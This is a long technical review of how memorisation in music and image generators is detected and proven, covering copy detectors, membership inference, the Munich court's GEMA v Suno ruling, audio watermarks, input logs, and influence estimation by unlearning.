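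Later detectors look for other kinds of copying, such as a new picture of someone in the training data, which can leak that person's identity. *LCMem* (Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz, 2025) combines copy detection with recognising the same person in different images. Its main network gave an output showing a person from the training data a higher score than one showing a new person 99.6% of the time. A second version, which can also check images while the generator is still removing noise, did so 94.4% of the time.

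*Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) combines descriptors of small patches, overall content and texture. Its test set has about 1,200 pairs, but only about 25 are near-exact copies, so missing one lowers recall by four percentage points. *CopyJudge* (2025) has several vision-language models debate whether two images are substantially similar, but somebody must first supply the image that the output may have copied.

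Partial copies remain hard to detect and measure. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) replaced 25%, 50% or all of an image with patches from another. SSCD and PDF-Embedding could detect broad resemblance but were less reliable at measuring how much of the image was reused. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' test, the best method found only 58% of images shrunk to half size and placed on another photograph.

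### Edited files and new renderings

Like a neural audio fingerprint, SSCD learns to match edited copies of the same file and treats another rendering as a non-match. It should still find nearly exact generated copies. The clearest copies that Nasr and colleagues found were at a distance of less than 0.05 from their originals, and heavy JPEG compression alone produces a distance of about 0.02. A redrawn object or layout is more like a cover version, which the audio fingerprint NMFP almost never found.

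Some music collections already group recordings by song, so researchers can train on real covers, as the ByteCover researchers did. Images have no comparable labels, so Wang and colleagues had to ask people to judge how much two pictures had in common. Their annotators each graded 4,000 pairs and were unsure about roughly 600, which the group settled by vote.

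## What a match proves about memorisation

Two pictures can look alike because they fit the same caption, and two songs can sound alike because they use the same lyrics. A match is therefore good evidence of memorisation only if the resemblance would be very unlikely without memorisation. In GEMA v Suno, a lawsuit over six songs, the judges had good grounds to find that Suno's model had memorised music. But the evidence is stronger for some of the songs than for others, and it doesn't show how often the model reproduces them.

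### Other explanations for a match

The strength of the evidence depends on how likely such a match is if the model memorised the training item, and how likely it is otherwise. Bayes' rule combines the two probabilities:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match if memorised) / P(match if not memorised)

Suppose 1 output in 100 reproduces a memorised song, and a detector flags 90% of those outputs. If it also flags 4% of the others, a flagged output has about a 19% chance of being memorised. If it flags only 0.01% of the others, the chance is about 99%. An auditor therefore needs to know how often equally close matches occur for reasons other than memorisation. The table lists the main reasons and a control for each. Unseen songs are songs the model did not train on.

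| Other explanation | Control | Result that favours memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Compare outputs with unseen songs, and repeat the generation | Outputs match training songs more closely than unseen ones, and the match recurs |
| Common musical material | Search other works for the passage | The passage is rare outside the training song |
| Constraint by the prompt | Remove part of the prompt, and try prompts based on unseen songs | The match survives, or prompts for unseen songs don't produce their tunes |
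| Shared source or duplicate | Search the training data for other versions | Only one training item contains the passage |
| Audio the user supplied | Generate without it, or supply an unseen recording | The match survives, or the output follows the unseen recording less closely |

Comparing outputs with unseen songs also helps measure how much overlap comes from common material. The unseen songs should be similar to the training songs in genre and popularity, because musicians imitate hits more than obscure songs. Songs released after training ended are the safest choice, unless they are new versions of older songs. Songs held back from training are suitable only if the training set contains no duplicates of them, and some of MixAudio's held-back songs did have duplicates there.

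Repeating the generation can rule out chance. If 1% of outputs resembled a song by accident, six or more matches in eight independent attempts would happen less than once in 30 billion sets of eight. But a prompt that forces a resemblance will do so every time, so repetition can't rule out the prompt as the cause. The auditor also has to count the attempts that produced no match.

If a match survives after part of the prompt is removed, that part wasn't necessary for it. A lost match is ambiguous, because the removed part may have either supplied the shared music or triggered a memorised passage. Neutune's copied stem, for example, stopped appearing when the researchers removed the context. Checking whether the removed part contains the matching music helps distinguish the two explanations. A song's title contains none of its notes, so if adding the title brings back the tune, the notes must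 come from somewhere else.

When the training set contains duplicates of a song, an auditor may be able to show that the model memorised the composition without knowing which recording it came from. For example, if the set includes a studio recording, a live version and three covers, the model could have learned the tune from any of them.

Many generators, including Suno's, accept a recording as part of the prompt. An output may resemble this recording only because it follows the prompt. To test this, the auditor can supply a similar recording that wasn't in the training data. If the output resembles that one just as closely, memorisation isn't needed to explain the first match. Such a test might have shown how many of MixAudio's 31 ambiguous copies came from memorisation.

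### Testing whether a song was in the training data

A model can have memorised a song only if some version of it was in the training data. Developers often keep that data secret, so researchers have developed membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether the model was trained on a given item. White-box methods use the model's internal workings, and black-box methods use only its outputs. Even a correct positive result doesn't prove memorisation, because a model can train on a song without retaining enough to reproduce it.

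*Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (Chow, Samiullah and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of method on MuseGAN, which writes notes for five instruments. MuseGAN's generator writes pieces, and its discriminator learns to distinguish them from real training pieces. If the discriminator has memorised the training pieces, it should score them higher than other real music. Chow and colleagues trained MuseGAN on half of a collection, ranked all the pieces by the discriminator's score, and labelled the top half as training pieces. This found 50.4% of the training pieces on average, while guessing would have found 49.7%.

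Chow and colleagues then trained a second model on a tenth of the collection for ten times as many steps, which should have increased memorisation. The same method found only 11% of the training pieces. They describe this as a worse result, but 10% of the pieces were training pieces, so guessing would have found about 10%. The results for both models are close to chance. Their black-box method, which measured how close generated pieces came to each candidate, also failed.

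*Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) reported much better results. Their system writes a description of the candidate track and has the model under test generate music from it. A small neural network then uses embeddings of both recordings to predict whether the candidate was in the training data. Liu and colleagues trained this network on two generators whose training data they knew and tested it on a third, repeating this for AudioLDM2, Mustango and Stable Audio Open. The network did best on Stable Audio Open, where it was right 98.6% of the time. It wrongly flagged 1.9% of the unseen tracks and missed 1.0% of the training tracks.

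However, all the unseen tracks were AI-generated. To make the two groups alike in genre and instruments, Liu and colleagues described each training track and had another generator, Jam, produce music to fit the description. The network receives an embedding of the candidate itself, so it could do well just by recognising Jam's sound.

Several of their results suggest that this happened. The most accurate embedding counted how often each token of a neural codec occurred, which reveals little about the tune. For AudioLDM2, ten training pairs were enough for 96.6% accuracy. Liu and colleagues also had the general-purpose model Gemini rate, from 0 to 10, how similar each candidate was to the music generated from its description. The average was 7.44 for training tracks and 6.94 for unseen ones, a small difference given that the classifier is almost always right.

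Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the signal may depend on how they made the unseen tracks. In an earlier study they cite, Proboszcz and colleagues used standard training and test splits of public collections. Their method did little better than chance on individual AudioLDM2 tracks, compared with 97.5% accuracy in the new study. Until someone repeats the new test with unseen human recordings, a positive result is weak evidence that a model trained on a particular song.

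### GEMA v Suno

GEMA didn't need membership inference, because Suno didn't dispute that the six songs were in its training data. Suno had copied them from YouTube by bypassing a technical barrier to downloading, according to the judgment (LG München I, 2026).

GEMA made 338 prompts from the lyrics, titles and styles of the six songs, repeating the same prompt between 4 and 176 times per song. It submitted one resulting track for each song. The table gives the number of prompts and some of the similarities the judges found.

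| Song | Prompts | Similarities in the submitted track |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | Nearly identical chorus melody, with the same key and tempo |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | A matching note for every note of the verse melody, with slight changes of rhythm |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | Slightly altered verse and chorus melodies, and a simplified bass riff |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | A verse melody that differs by one note |
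| "Rasputin" | 8 | The same rhythm, but a chorus melody that only partly overlaps |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus only) | 4 | Largely the same melody, over a bass that alternates between two notes |

The Munich Regional Court I concluded on 31 July 2026 that Suno's model had memorised all six songs. The judges reasoned that the prompts did not specify the music and that the matches were too long and complex to be chance. They also found that Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation.

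The judges compared the music themselves, because the legal test is whether an average listener would recognise the original. They considered reports from experts hired by both sides but refused Suno's requests for a court-appointed expert. Their approach is reasonable for judging recognisability, but listening can't show why two choruses sound alike. An expert with access to the model could have tested the other explanations, for instance by removing the lyrics.

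Suno also objected to the number of attempts. The judges answered that repeating an identical prompt doesn't steer the model, because the probabilities stay the same each time. That is correct, but more attempts still make an unusual output more likely to turn up. Suno produces two tracks per prompt, so GEMA had about 352 versions of "Atemlos" to choose from.

Chance is an implausible explanation despite this selection. If each track had a one-in-a-billion chance of such a close match, the chance of at least one in 352 tracks would be about one in 2.8 million. But the selected tracks don't show how often the model produces a copy. GEMA said that other tracks also infringed and that it had chosen the clearest examples, but it never submitted the others for these songs. The court therefore rejected GEMA's claim that Suno made the songs available whenever users wanted them.

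### Whether the lyrics could have produced the tunes

Suno argued that the lyrics had caused the resemblance, because their syllables and stresses determine the rhythm and shape the melody. The judges accepted that a stressed syllable usually falls on a strong beat, and that words can affect the length of notes. But they pointed out that the same words can fit completely different melodies, chords and tempos.

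The argument is somewhat persuasive for "Rasputin". The generated chorus has the original's rhythm, which the lyrics may partly explain, but its melody only partly matches. The verse resembles a Turkish folk song, so the model could have learned part of it from recordings of that song. The track moves from a folk-like verse to a major-key chorus, as the original does, but the evidence that the model memorised this particular song is still weaker than for the others.

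The style labels also explain some similarities. GEMA used the labels "80s, Synth pop, male voices" in its prompts for "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young". The judges counted the cool synthesiser sound of both generated tracks as a similarity to the originals, but GEMA had asked for a sound like that.

Nearly every note of the "Forever Young" verse has the right pitch, which neither the lyrics nor the style label explains. The bass riff in "Daddy Cool" has no words, so the lyrics can't have determined its notes.

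Lyrics can also influence the music through associations that a model learned in training. In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) studied ACE-Step 1.5, an open model that turns lyrics into songs. They entered the lyrics of 2,000 songs by 100 artists, replacing any mention of an artist's own name. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the artist from the model's internal representation of the lyrics. It was right for 34.4% of the songs it had not been trained on, compared with 8.5% for a classifier based on the words alone and 1% for guessing.

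Some of this information reached the generated audio. A classifier identified the artist from the sound of the generated songs 10.9% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the original recordings. Lyrics may therefore lead a model towards an artist's style even if the model has not memorised the song. This could explain a similar mood or arrangement in Suno's tracks, but not a long sequence of matching notes.

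The Munich Regional Court I also cites a study in which Roh and colleagues replaced the words of songs with nonsense that sounded similar. Suno still produced music close to the originals, so it doesn't need the exact words. But the nonsense kept the rhythm and rhymes of the lyrics, so the study doesn't show how much the output depends on them.

A better control would be to enter the lyrics, titles and styles of songs released after the model was trained. If lyrics largely determine the tune, Suno should often produce the real melodies of songs that weren't in its training data. An auditor could also enter the "Atemlos" lyrics with a different title and style. Suno says it now blocks known lyrics, so outsiders could no longer easily run these tests.

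### Whether the weights could hold the songs

Suno also argued that its weights were too small to hold even 1% of the training data. The judges considered this irrelevant, because GEMA had to show only that the model had memorised six songs.

The arithmetic supports them. Suno trained on millions of recordings, and 1% of just one million is 10,000, over 1,600 times as many as GEMA's case required. A model could therefore store a few songs even though the limit prevents it from storing everything.

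A composition also takes up far less space than a recording. At MusicGen's rate of about 2,200 bits per second, a 200-second song takes about 440,000 bits. A 500-note melody takes 5,000 bits if each note's pitch and length together take ten bits, and less if the chorus repeats. The model may need more space than this to store a tune in its weights, but it doesn't have to store the whole recording to reproduce the melody.

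Suno asked why its model would have memorised these six songs in particular. They are hits, and Suno itself said that training data can contain several versions of a work and that this strengthens the link between a song's title or lyrics and its music. That is a plausible explanation for the memorisation. GEMA also chose which songs to include in the lawsuit. Only 338 of the 3,779 prompts it sent Suno were for these six, so the model may reproduce them more readily than most other songs.

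### Similarity, memorisation and infringement

Listeners can judge whether two songs are similar from the songs alone, but finding out whether a model memorised one of them also requires evidence about how the model produced the other. Whether anyone infringed copyright depends on further facts, such as who owns the work and whether a licence or legal exception applies.

A match, memorisation and copyright infringement don't always occur together. A generator that follows a user's recording can produce a close copy of a song it never memorised. A model that has memorised a nineteenth-century waltz can reproduce the tune without infringing, because the copyright has expired. An output can infringe even if it is mostly new. Under the test the Munich judges applied, copying a small part of a song is enough if that part is original and recognisable, so a low similarity score for the whole song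 doesn't rule out infringement.

In GEMA v Suno, the Munich Regional Court I held that memorising the songs in the model's weights was a form of reproduction under German law. The judges accepted that nobody could point to particular weights that contained a song. They compared the model to a type of JPEG file in which the information about an image is spread throughout the file. EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. The judges held that this exception doesn't cover works that remain in the model after training. The judgment is not final.

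The judges also applied US law to the copies that Suno had made for training. They found that these copies infringed copyright, but did not decide whether the model's weights were copies too. They rejected Suno's fair use defence partly because the model had produced such similar songs.

The same court had decided GEMA v OpenAI in November 2025, a case about ChatGPT reproducing lyrics from nine German songs in response to simple requests. The evidence of memorisation was more straightforward than in the Suno case, because the requests did not contain the lyrics and words are easier to compare than melodies. In this case too, the judges found that the model had memorised the works and that this was a form of reproduction.

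A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in Getty Images v Stability AI. Getty had dropped its main claims about training and outputs during the trial, but it still argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK, because training the model had involved copying Getty's photographs. The judge held that an infringing copy must contain, or have once contained, a copy of the work, and found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained one. She later gave Getty permission to appeal.

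The two courts had different evidence. GEMA relied on recognisable outputs to show that the songs were in the weights, whereas Getty's remaining claim did not depend on whether the model could reproduce a particular photograph. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) had already shown that Stable Diffusion could reproduce 94 of its training images. The English ruling is therefore better read as a finding about Getty's photographs than as proof that a model's weights can't store an image.

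Suno asked the Munich judges to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, but they considered its existing case law clear enough. In Like Company v Google, a Hungarian court had referred related questions in 2025, including whether training a chatbot on press articles counts as reproducing them. German appeal courts must follow the Court of Justice's interpretation of EU copyright law, so the result in GEMA v Suno could change even if the finding of memorisation stands.

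## Watermarks, input records and influence estimates

GEMA had to infer from the sound of six tracks what Suno's model had memorised. Provenance methods use other evidence, such as a signal hidden in the audio, a log of the generator's inputs, or how the model's behaviour changes when someone alters its weights. Depending on the method, this evidence may show which system made a track, whether a recording was in the training data, which recordings the user supplied, or which training tracks influenced the result. None of these is the same as finding a copy, and influence is especially hard to establish.

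### Which system made a track

Suno is adding watermarks to the songs it generates, as Tate reported in *Suno Is Adding Audio Watermarks So AI-Generated Songs Are More Easily Identifiable* (2026). The company is combining the watermarks with audio fingerprints so that other platforms can recognise its tracks, according to Webrazzi's *Suno, yapay zeka ile üretilen şarkılara ses filigranı ekleyecek* (2026). The fingerprints presumably come from Suno's own output, not from the songs its model trained on.

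AudioSeal, a typical modern watermarking system, uses one neural network to add a faint signal to a recording and another to detect it. In *DualMark*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) tested it on music from AudioLDM, an open generator. The detector sorted 97% of marked and unmarked tracks correctly. But anyone who runs an open model can delete the step that adds the mark, and accuracy then falls to 50%, no better than guessing. Suno's users can't delete that step because Suno runs its model on its own servers. For open models, DualMark avoids the problem by training the generator itself to produce the mark. Its detector was also right 97% of the time, or 89% after the researchers added white noise.

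Signed metadata is a record attached to the file with a cryptographic signature. The main standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), lets programs record which tool made the file and how it was later edited. Anyone can check the signature to see who signed the record and whether it has changed since, but a valid signature doesn't prove that the record is true. Converting the file or uploading it to a platform can remove the record. A watermark or fingerprint can then link the audio to a stored copy, which is the use Kazempourradi and colleagues intended for the fingerprints they tested.

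Detectors of AI-made audio don't need a watermark or an input record. Most generators have decoders that build sound in stages, each turning a short series of values into a longer one. This leaves faint peaks of energy at regular frequency intervals. An earlier detector from the streaming service Deezer found these peaks with more than 99% accuracy, but changing a track's speed moves the peaks away from the expected frequencies.

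*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) solved this by using a logarithmic frequency scale. If a generator leaves peaks at 8,000 and 11,200 Hz, playing the track 25% faster moves them to 10,000 and 14,000 Hz. The gap between them grows from 3,200 to 4,000 Hz, but the ratio is still 1.4, so both peaks move the same distance on a logarithmic scale. The detector slides a learned pattern of peaks along this scale and uses the best fit as its score. The position of the best fit also shows the change in speed.

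The researchers trained the old and new detectors on speed-changed tracks and tested them at 0.7 to 1.4 times the original speed. On tracks from Suno's version 5, the new detector had 99% precision and about 98% recall, compared with 77% and about 60% for the old one. (The recall figures here follow from the published precision and F1 scores.)

Changing the pitch without the tempo left the detector's precision at 99% but cut its recall to about 16%. Its scores still separated AI-made tracks from human ones quite well, so a lower threshold would probably recover many of the missed tracks. The detector needs retraining for each new generator, and Dugelay and colleagues didn't test it against equalisation or compression.

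None of these methods can find a copied song. The watermark and the metadata identify the generator, regardless of the tune. The peaks depend on the decoder's design, and models with the same design leave the same peaks even after training on different music. All three methods would therefore give the same result for Suno's version of "Atemlos" as for an original Suno song. The methods can still help an investigator by showing which company's training data to search.

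### Marks hidden in training music

Membership inference relies on traces that a recording happens to leave in a model. A musician could instead hide a signal in a recording before releasing it, then check whether a generator's outputs contain that signal.

Epple, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models*, tried this with the smallest version of MusicGen. They trained it further on about 4,300 ten-second clips, half of them marked, and trained a second copy on the same clips without marks. They then added the same kind of mark to the openings of 200 other clips, gave these openings to both models, and ran a detector on the continuations.

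They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random output from the model trained on marked clips scores higher than one from the clean model. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Mark | AUC | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Steady tone at 440 Hz | 0.78 | Clearly audible |
| Steady tone at 10 Hz | 0.71 | Easy to filter out |
| AudioSeal, applied once | 0.49 | No detectable effect on the outputs |
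| AudioSeal, applied 25 times | 0.60 | Audible distortion |
| AudioSeal, applied 50 times | 0.71 | Severe distortion |

AudioSeal failed because its mark rarely survives MusicGen's encoder. After a recording passed through the encoder and decoder, the AudioSeal detector was right only 57% of the time. An encoder that discards inaudible detail also tends to discard inaudible marks, so the model never learns them. Applying the mark 50 times raised accuracy to 89% but ruined the music.

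An AUC of 0.71 can correspond to a detection rate far below 71%. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the clean model's outputs would catch only about 6% of the other model's. Averaging the scores of many outputs would give a much clearer result. But the auditor would need to know how a clean version of the same model scores, and an outsider testing Suno has no such version.

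Detection also depends on the share of clips that are marked. The AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.68 when the 440 Hz tone was in 10% of the clips instead of half. One musician's work would make up far less than 10% of a commercial training set.

Another weakness is that the prompts already contained the mark, and even the clean model sometimes continued a tone from the prompt. In a better test, the tone in the training clips changed from 440 to 880 Hz after five seconds, and the prompts contained only the first tone. A model that switches to 880 Hz has probably learned to do so from the marked clips. The AUC was only 0.57 with one continuation per prompt, but it rose to 0.73 when the researchers generated 20 and kept the highest-scoring one. With an inaudible version, which changed from 5 to 15 Hz, the AUC stayed close to chance however many continuations they generated.

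Tralie, Amery and colleagues, in *Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models*, used a simpler mark. They added a quieter copy of each recording to itself after a very short delay:

marked(n) = original(n) + 0.4 × original(n − d)

n counts audio values, at 44,100 per second, and d is the delay, between 50 and 100 values. A delay of 75 values lasts 1.7 milliseconds, too short for a listener to notice a separate echo, but it strengthens some frequencies and weakens others in a pattern that repeats every 588 Hz. The detector takes the logarithm of the spectrum and measures how strongly the result repeats at the spacing for each possible delay. A hidden echo produces a peak at its own delay.

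The researchers tested three kinds of model that convert one sound into another, such as a voice into a violin. They trained separate models on drums, singing and guitar, with the echo in every training clip. All three kinds reproduced the echo when they later converted recordings that didn't contain it. This is stronger evidence than a continued tone, because the input recording can't have supplied the echo.

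Tralie and colleagues report the height of the peak, not a detection rate. The peak was highest for DDSP, the smallest model with about 5 million weights, lower for RAVE, with 32 million, and lowest for Dance Diffusion, with 222 million, where delays of 75 and 76 were sometimes confused. The peak was also weaker when they took a Dance Diffusion model already trained on clean music and trained it further on marked clips, which is closer to how a developer might use new recordings. The trend is a bad sign for detecting marks in the output of commercial generators, which are probably much larger, although the three models also differ in design.

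Pitch shifting also weakens the mark, because raising a recording's pitch by 25% shortens an echo delay from 75 to 60. Developers often shift the pitch of training clips to add variety. The echo was still detectable when 90% of RAVE's training clips were pitch-shifted by random amounts, but the peak was lower.

There are only 51 whole-number delays from 50 to 100, too few to give every musician a different one. A longer pattern of many tiny echoes can hold much more information, and such patterns survived training in DDSP and RAVE.

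DualMark can also mark training data, but only if the developer changes how the model is trained. Yang and colleagues put a seven-bit code identifying the source in every training clip. They then added a second term to AudioLDM's training loss that penalises the model when a decoder can't read the right code from its output. Using 1,000 clips in ten genres, and treating each genre as a separate source, they reached an AUC of 0.92 and a recall of 84%. Without the extra term, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, and recall was 0.1%.

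It is also unclear what DualMark's codes show about an output. The training captions named the genre, so the model may simply have learned to add the jazz code whenever the prompt contains the word "jazz". The seven-bit codes can distinguish only 128 sources, enough for a few catalogues but not for individual songs.

Watermarks don't help detect copying of music that was released without one. A record label could hide an echo in a new edition of "Atemlos", but Suno had already copied the unmarked song from YouTube. A watermark is also specific to one recording, so a model that learned the tune from an unmarked cover wouldn't reproduce the watermark.

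### Records of what went in

If a generator logs the recordings a user supplies, its operator doesn't have to guess which ones were used. Morreale and colleagues proposed building such records into the generator from the start, an approach they call attribution by design. Neutune's generator, MixAudio, works this way. For each stem and section, it logs the prompt recording and any other stems from the song used as context.

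A log entry shows that a recording went into the generator but not that it affected the music. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* therefore tests whether changing an input changes the output. It replaces either the prompt or the context with one from another song, keeps the other input the same, and generates the stem again.

They compared timbre using the broad shape of the spectrum and harmony using the strength of each of the 12 note names in every bar. Unrelated clips scored 0.66 for timbre and 0.02 for harmony. A stem from a real song scored 0.92 for timbre against its own prompt and 0.20 for harmony against its own context. Harmony scores are low even for real songs because a guitar part and its accompaniment seldom play all the same notes. The table shows each similarity before and after the swap, including results for ACE-Step, which accepts the same two kinds of input.

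| Input replaced | Similarity measured | MixAudio | ACE-Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Timbre, to the new prompt | 0.63 → 0.89 | 0.69 → 0.85 |
| Prompt | Timbre, to the old prompt | 0.92 → 0.64 | 0.88 → 0.70 |
| Prompt | Harmony, to the unchanged context | 0.20 → 0.22 | 0.10 → 0.06 |
| Context | Harmony, to the new context | 0.00 → 0.21 | 0.00 → 0.06 |
| Context | Harmony, to the old context | 0.21 → 0.02 | 0.10 → 0.06 |
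| Context | Timbre, to the unchanged prompt | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.88 → 0.87 |

In MixAudio, timbre followed the prompt and harmony followed the context, and changing one barely affected the other. In ACE-Step, timbre also followed the prompt, but harmony mostly did not follow the context. A log of ACE-Step's inputs would therefore list a context recording that had hardly any effect on the harmony.

Some of the change in harmony may come from the song's key label rather than the recording. MixAudio receives the key and beat positions as separate inputs, and the researchers replaced these along with the context. Two of the four test collections had no key labels, which limits this effect, but the table averages all four.

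Neutune plans to use the log for payments. It would credit the prompt's owner for contributing to the recording and the context's owner for contributing to the composition. The researchers say this division reflects how the model behaves and is not based on copyright law.

An input log leaves out everything the model learned in training. Neutune's own memorisation audit found a stem that reproduced a training recording, and that recording was missing from the log. The gap is much larger for a generator that takes text. A log of GEMA's session with Suno would show the lyrics, title and style of "Atemlos", but not the recording from which the model learned the tune.

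### Estimating influence by unlearning

Training data attribution tries to fill this gap by estimating how much each training track contributed to an output. A track's influence is usually defined as how much worse the model would be at producing that output if it had never trained on the track. Retraining the model without the track would measure this, but every track tested requires another retrained model. Sony AI's model, for example, trained on 115,000 tracks, so testing all of them would require 115,000 retrained models.

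Choi, Koo and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, describe how Sony AI avoids this by reversing the question. They make the model forget the generated track, then check which training tracks it has become worse at predicting. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the model's loss on every training track. Sony AI uses a diffusion model, so the loss is the error in estimating the noise added to the track.
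2. Calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on the generated track.
3. Change the weights so that this loss goes up.
4. Measure the loss on every training track again.

The score of training track i is the increase in its loss:

score(i) = loss(i) after unlearning − loss(i) before unlearning

If the loss on one track rises from 0.200 to 0.230 and the loss on another rises from 0.200 to 0.201, the first track scores 0.030 and the second 0.001, so the method treats the first as far more influential.

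Step 3 could easily damage the whole model, which would raise the loss on everything. To prevent this, the method moves a weight less if it matters more to the training data as a whole:

new weight = old weight + gradient / (N × F)

N is the number of training tracks, and F is the weight's average squared gradient over those tracks. If two weights have the same gradient but one has an F ten times larger, that weight moves a tenth as far.

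Changing the weights takes about 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, and measuring the losses then takes about five hours on eight. Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the* (2026) estimates the cost at about $250 per generated track. At that price, analysing 1,000 tracks a day would cost $250,000 a day. A commercial training set could also contain far more than 115,000 tracks.

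Choi and colleagues tested the method by making the model unlearn 40 of its own training tracks, one at a time. Each unlearned track should rank first as the most affected. In an early version, it ranked about 6,616th on average, because the model pads short tracks with silence up to two minutes and had mostly unlearned the silence. Once they excluded the padding from the unlearning step, the unlearned track ranked first every time. The model's general sound quality didn't change.

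This test shows that the method can identify the source of an exact copy, which an ordinary fingerprint can do with much less computation. It doesn't show that the scores are right for new music, where the influence may come from thousands of tracks. To check that, researchers would have to remove the high-scoring tracks, retrain the model, and see whether it became worse at producing the output.

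Choi and colleagues instead generated 16 new tracks and compared their scores with those of other methods. The correlation was 0.46 with CLAP similarity and 0.32 with CLEWS. Influence differs from similarity, so we wouldn't expect perfect agreement, but these figures can't show which method is right.

News coverage went well beyond these results. Nikkei, a Japanese financial newspaper, reported that the technology could attribute 30% of a generated track to the Beatles and 10% to Queen. Complete Music Update points out that the method gives each training track a score, and that turning those scores into shares for artists would take much more work.

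### Tracks that rank high for every output

Influence scores are useful for dividing royalties only if they depend on the output. *ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) found that some methods give nearly the same ranking whatever the model generates. It tested methods that compare gradients and embedding-based searches, but not Sony AI's unlearning method.

One of their checks calculates the average correlation between the lists of scores for different outputs, ignoring the sign of each correlation. If three training tracks score 9, 2 and 1 for a ballad and 8, 2 and 1 for a techno track, the correlation is close to 1, and the scores hardly depend on the output.

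On a generator modelled on MusicLM, the average correlation for a method called TRAK was 0.99 at one stage but only 0.08 at another. The average for CLAP similarity was 0.58, so similarity search can have the same problem.

A method with this fault can still look impressive. GradCos, another example, picked almost the same group of training tracks for every output, yet the tracks in its groups were about 30 standard deviations more similar in timbre than those in random groups. When Han and colleagues removed the part of the scores common to all outputs, the tracks it picked were less alike than random ones.

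A low correlation doesn't prove that a method works, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. Han and colleagues therefore compared their checks with results from retraining, using a small model that writes piano notes. They say that all four checks ranked four attribution methods in the same order as retraining did, but in their published figures only two checks did, including the correlation check. TRAK was the best method, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with the effects of retraining, so even TRAK would be a weak basis for payments.

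Sony AI's method may have a similar problem. In one version, some very short tracks ranked high for many different targets. To reduce this, Choi and colleagues changed how they handled silence, but nobody has published an ARIA-style check of the final version.

Some training tracks may rank high for every output because they really affect everything the model makes. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, split each influence score into three parts. Suppose a track scores 3.0 for a certain output. Its average over all outputs is 1.8, which is the global part. Its average over outputs with similar score patterns is 0.7 higher, which is the group part. The remaining 0.5 is specific to this output.

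They applied this to MusicGen and another open generator, InspireMusic, using nine versions of six attribution methods. Every combination had substantial global and group parts. They also removed the 3,000 highest-scoring clips at each level, a tenth of the training set, and retrained the models. The results suggest that each level reflects a real effect on the outputs it covers.

A royalty scheme based on total scores would therefore pay the owners of some tracks for every song anyone generates. That might be fair if those tracks help the model make music of any kind. But a track can also have a high global score because it is unusual and the model predicts it badly, which gives it a large gradient. Its owner would then be paid because the model had learned the track poorly.

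### Similarity as a substitute for influence

People without access to a model's weights can't use unlearning or gradients, so they often use similarity to the training tracks as a stand-in for influence. In *TrueMuse*, Yu and Liu (2026) tested this by fine-tuning generators on one to six clips, so they knew exactly which music they had added. For example, they trained a model on one melody and asked it for a rock arrangement. They then searched for the added clips among 228,000 others.

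The best of four embeddings, a version of MERT, placed only 40% of the added clips among its first ten results. Further training on pairs of outputs and sources raised this to 44%. Averaged over all four embeddings, the search found 47% of clips chosen for an instrument, 31% of those chosen for a musician, 24% of melodies and 10% of clips chosen for a genre. Recall was also higher for Stable Audio Open (49%) than for AudioLDM2 (14%), perhaps because Stable Audio Open stays closer to the clips it trains on.

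Some of these misses may not be search errors, because each model had already trained on a large collection and an output could draw more on that music than on a few added clips. Yu and Liu also didn't test a version matching system such as CLEWS, which should be better at finding a rearranged melody. Even so, recall fell from 31% to 21% when the models trained on six clips instead of three, so tracing influence through a training set of millions of tracks is likely to be much harder.

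The table compares the methods by the access they need and their main weakness.

| Method | Question | Access needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output watermark | Which system made this track? | The generator, to add the mark, and its detector | Users of open models can skip the mark |
| Signed metadata (C2PA) | Which tool made or edited this file? | A tool that signs its files | Conversion or uploading can remove it |
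| Detector of AI-made audio | Did a known generator make this track? | The audio, and sample tracks from each generator | It misses new generators and many pitch-shifted tracks |
| Mark in training audio | Did the model train on marked recordings? | The recordings before release, then the model's outputs | Encoders discard inaudible marks, and older releases have none |
| Input record | Which recordings did the user supply? | The operator's logs | It omits music the model memorised in training |
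| Unlearning | Which training tracks influenced this output? | The weights and all the training data | It is expensive, and nobody has checked its scores for new music by retraining |
| Gradient comparison | Which training tracks influenced this output? | The weights and all the training data | The same tracks can rank high for every output |
| Similarity search | Which training tracks resemble this output? | The training data | A similar track may have had no influence, and an influential one may sound different |

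## Where in a generator's operation a check can be placed

Sony AI's influence estimates, at about $250 per track, cost far too much to run on every song a service generates. Matching is much cheaper and can be done at four points: before training, when a user enters a prompt, during or just after generation, and after a user uploads the track to a platform. Suno and its competitor Udio have described how they check prompts and how platforms can recognise their tracks. They have said much less about searching finished tracks for copied songs, which is the most direct way to find memorised output.

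| Point | Who holds the references | What the system compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, for unlicensed works | A fingerprinting company or rights holder | Training files with known recordings | Covers and unregistered recordings |
| Before training, for duplicates | The developer | Training files with one another | Other performances of the same song |
| At the prompt | Lyrics and fingerprinting companies | The user's words and uploads with known works | Songs the model memorised |
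| During generation | The developer | The unfinished track with the training set | Copies that the similarity measure scores low |
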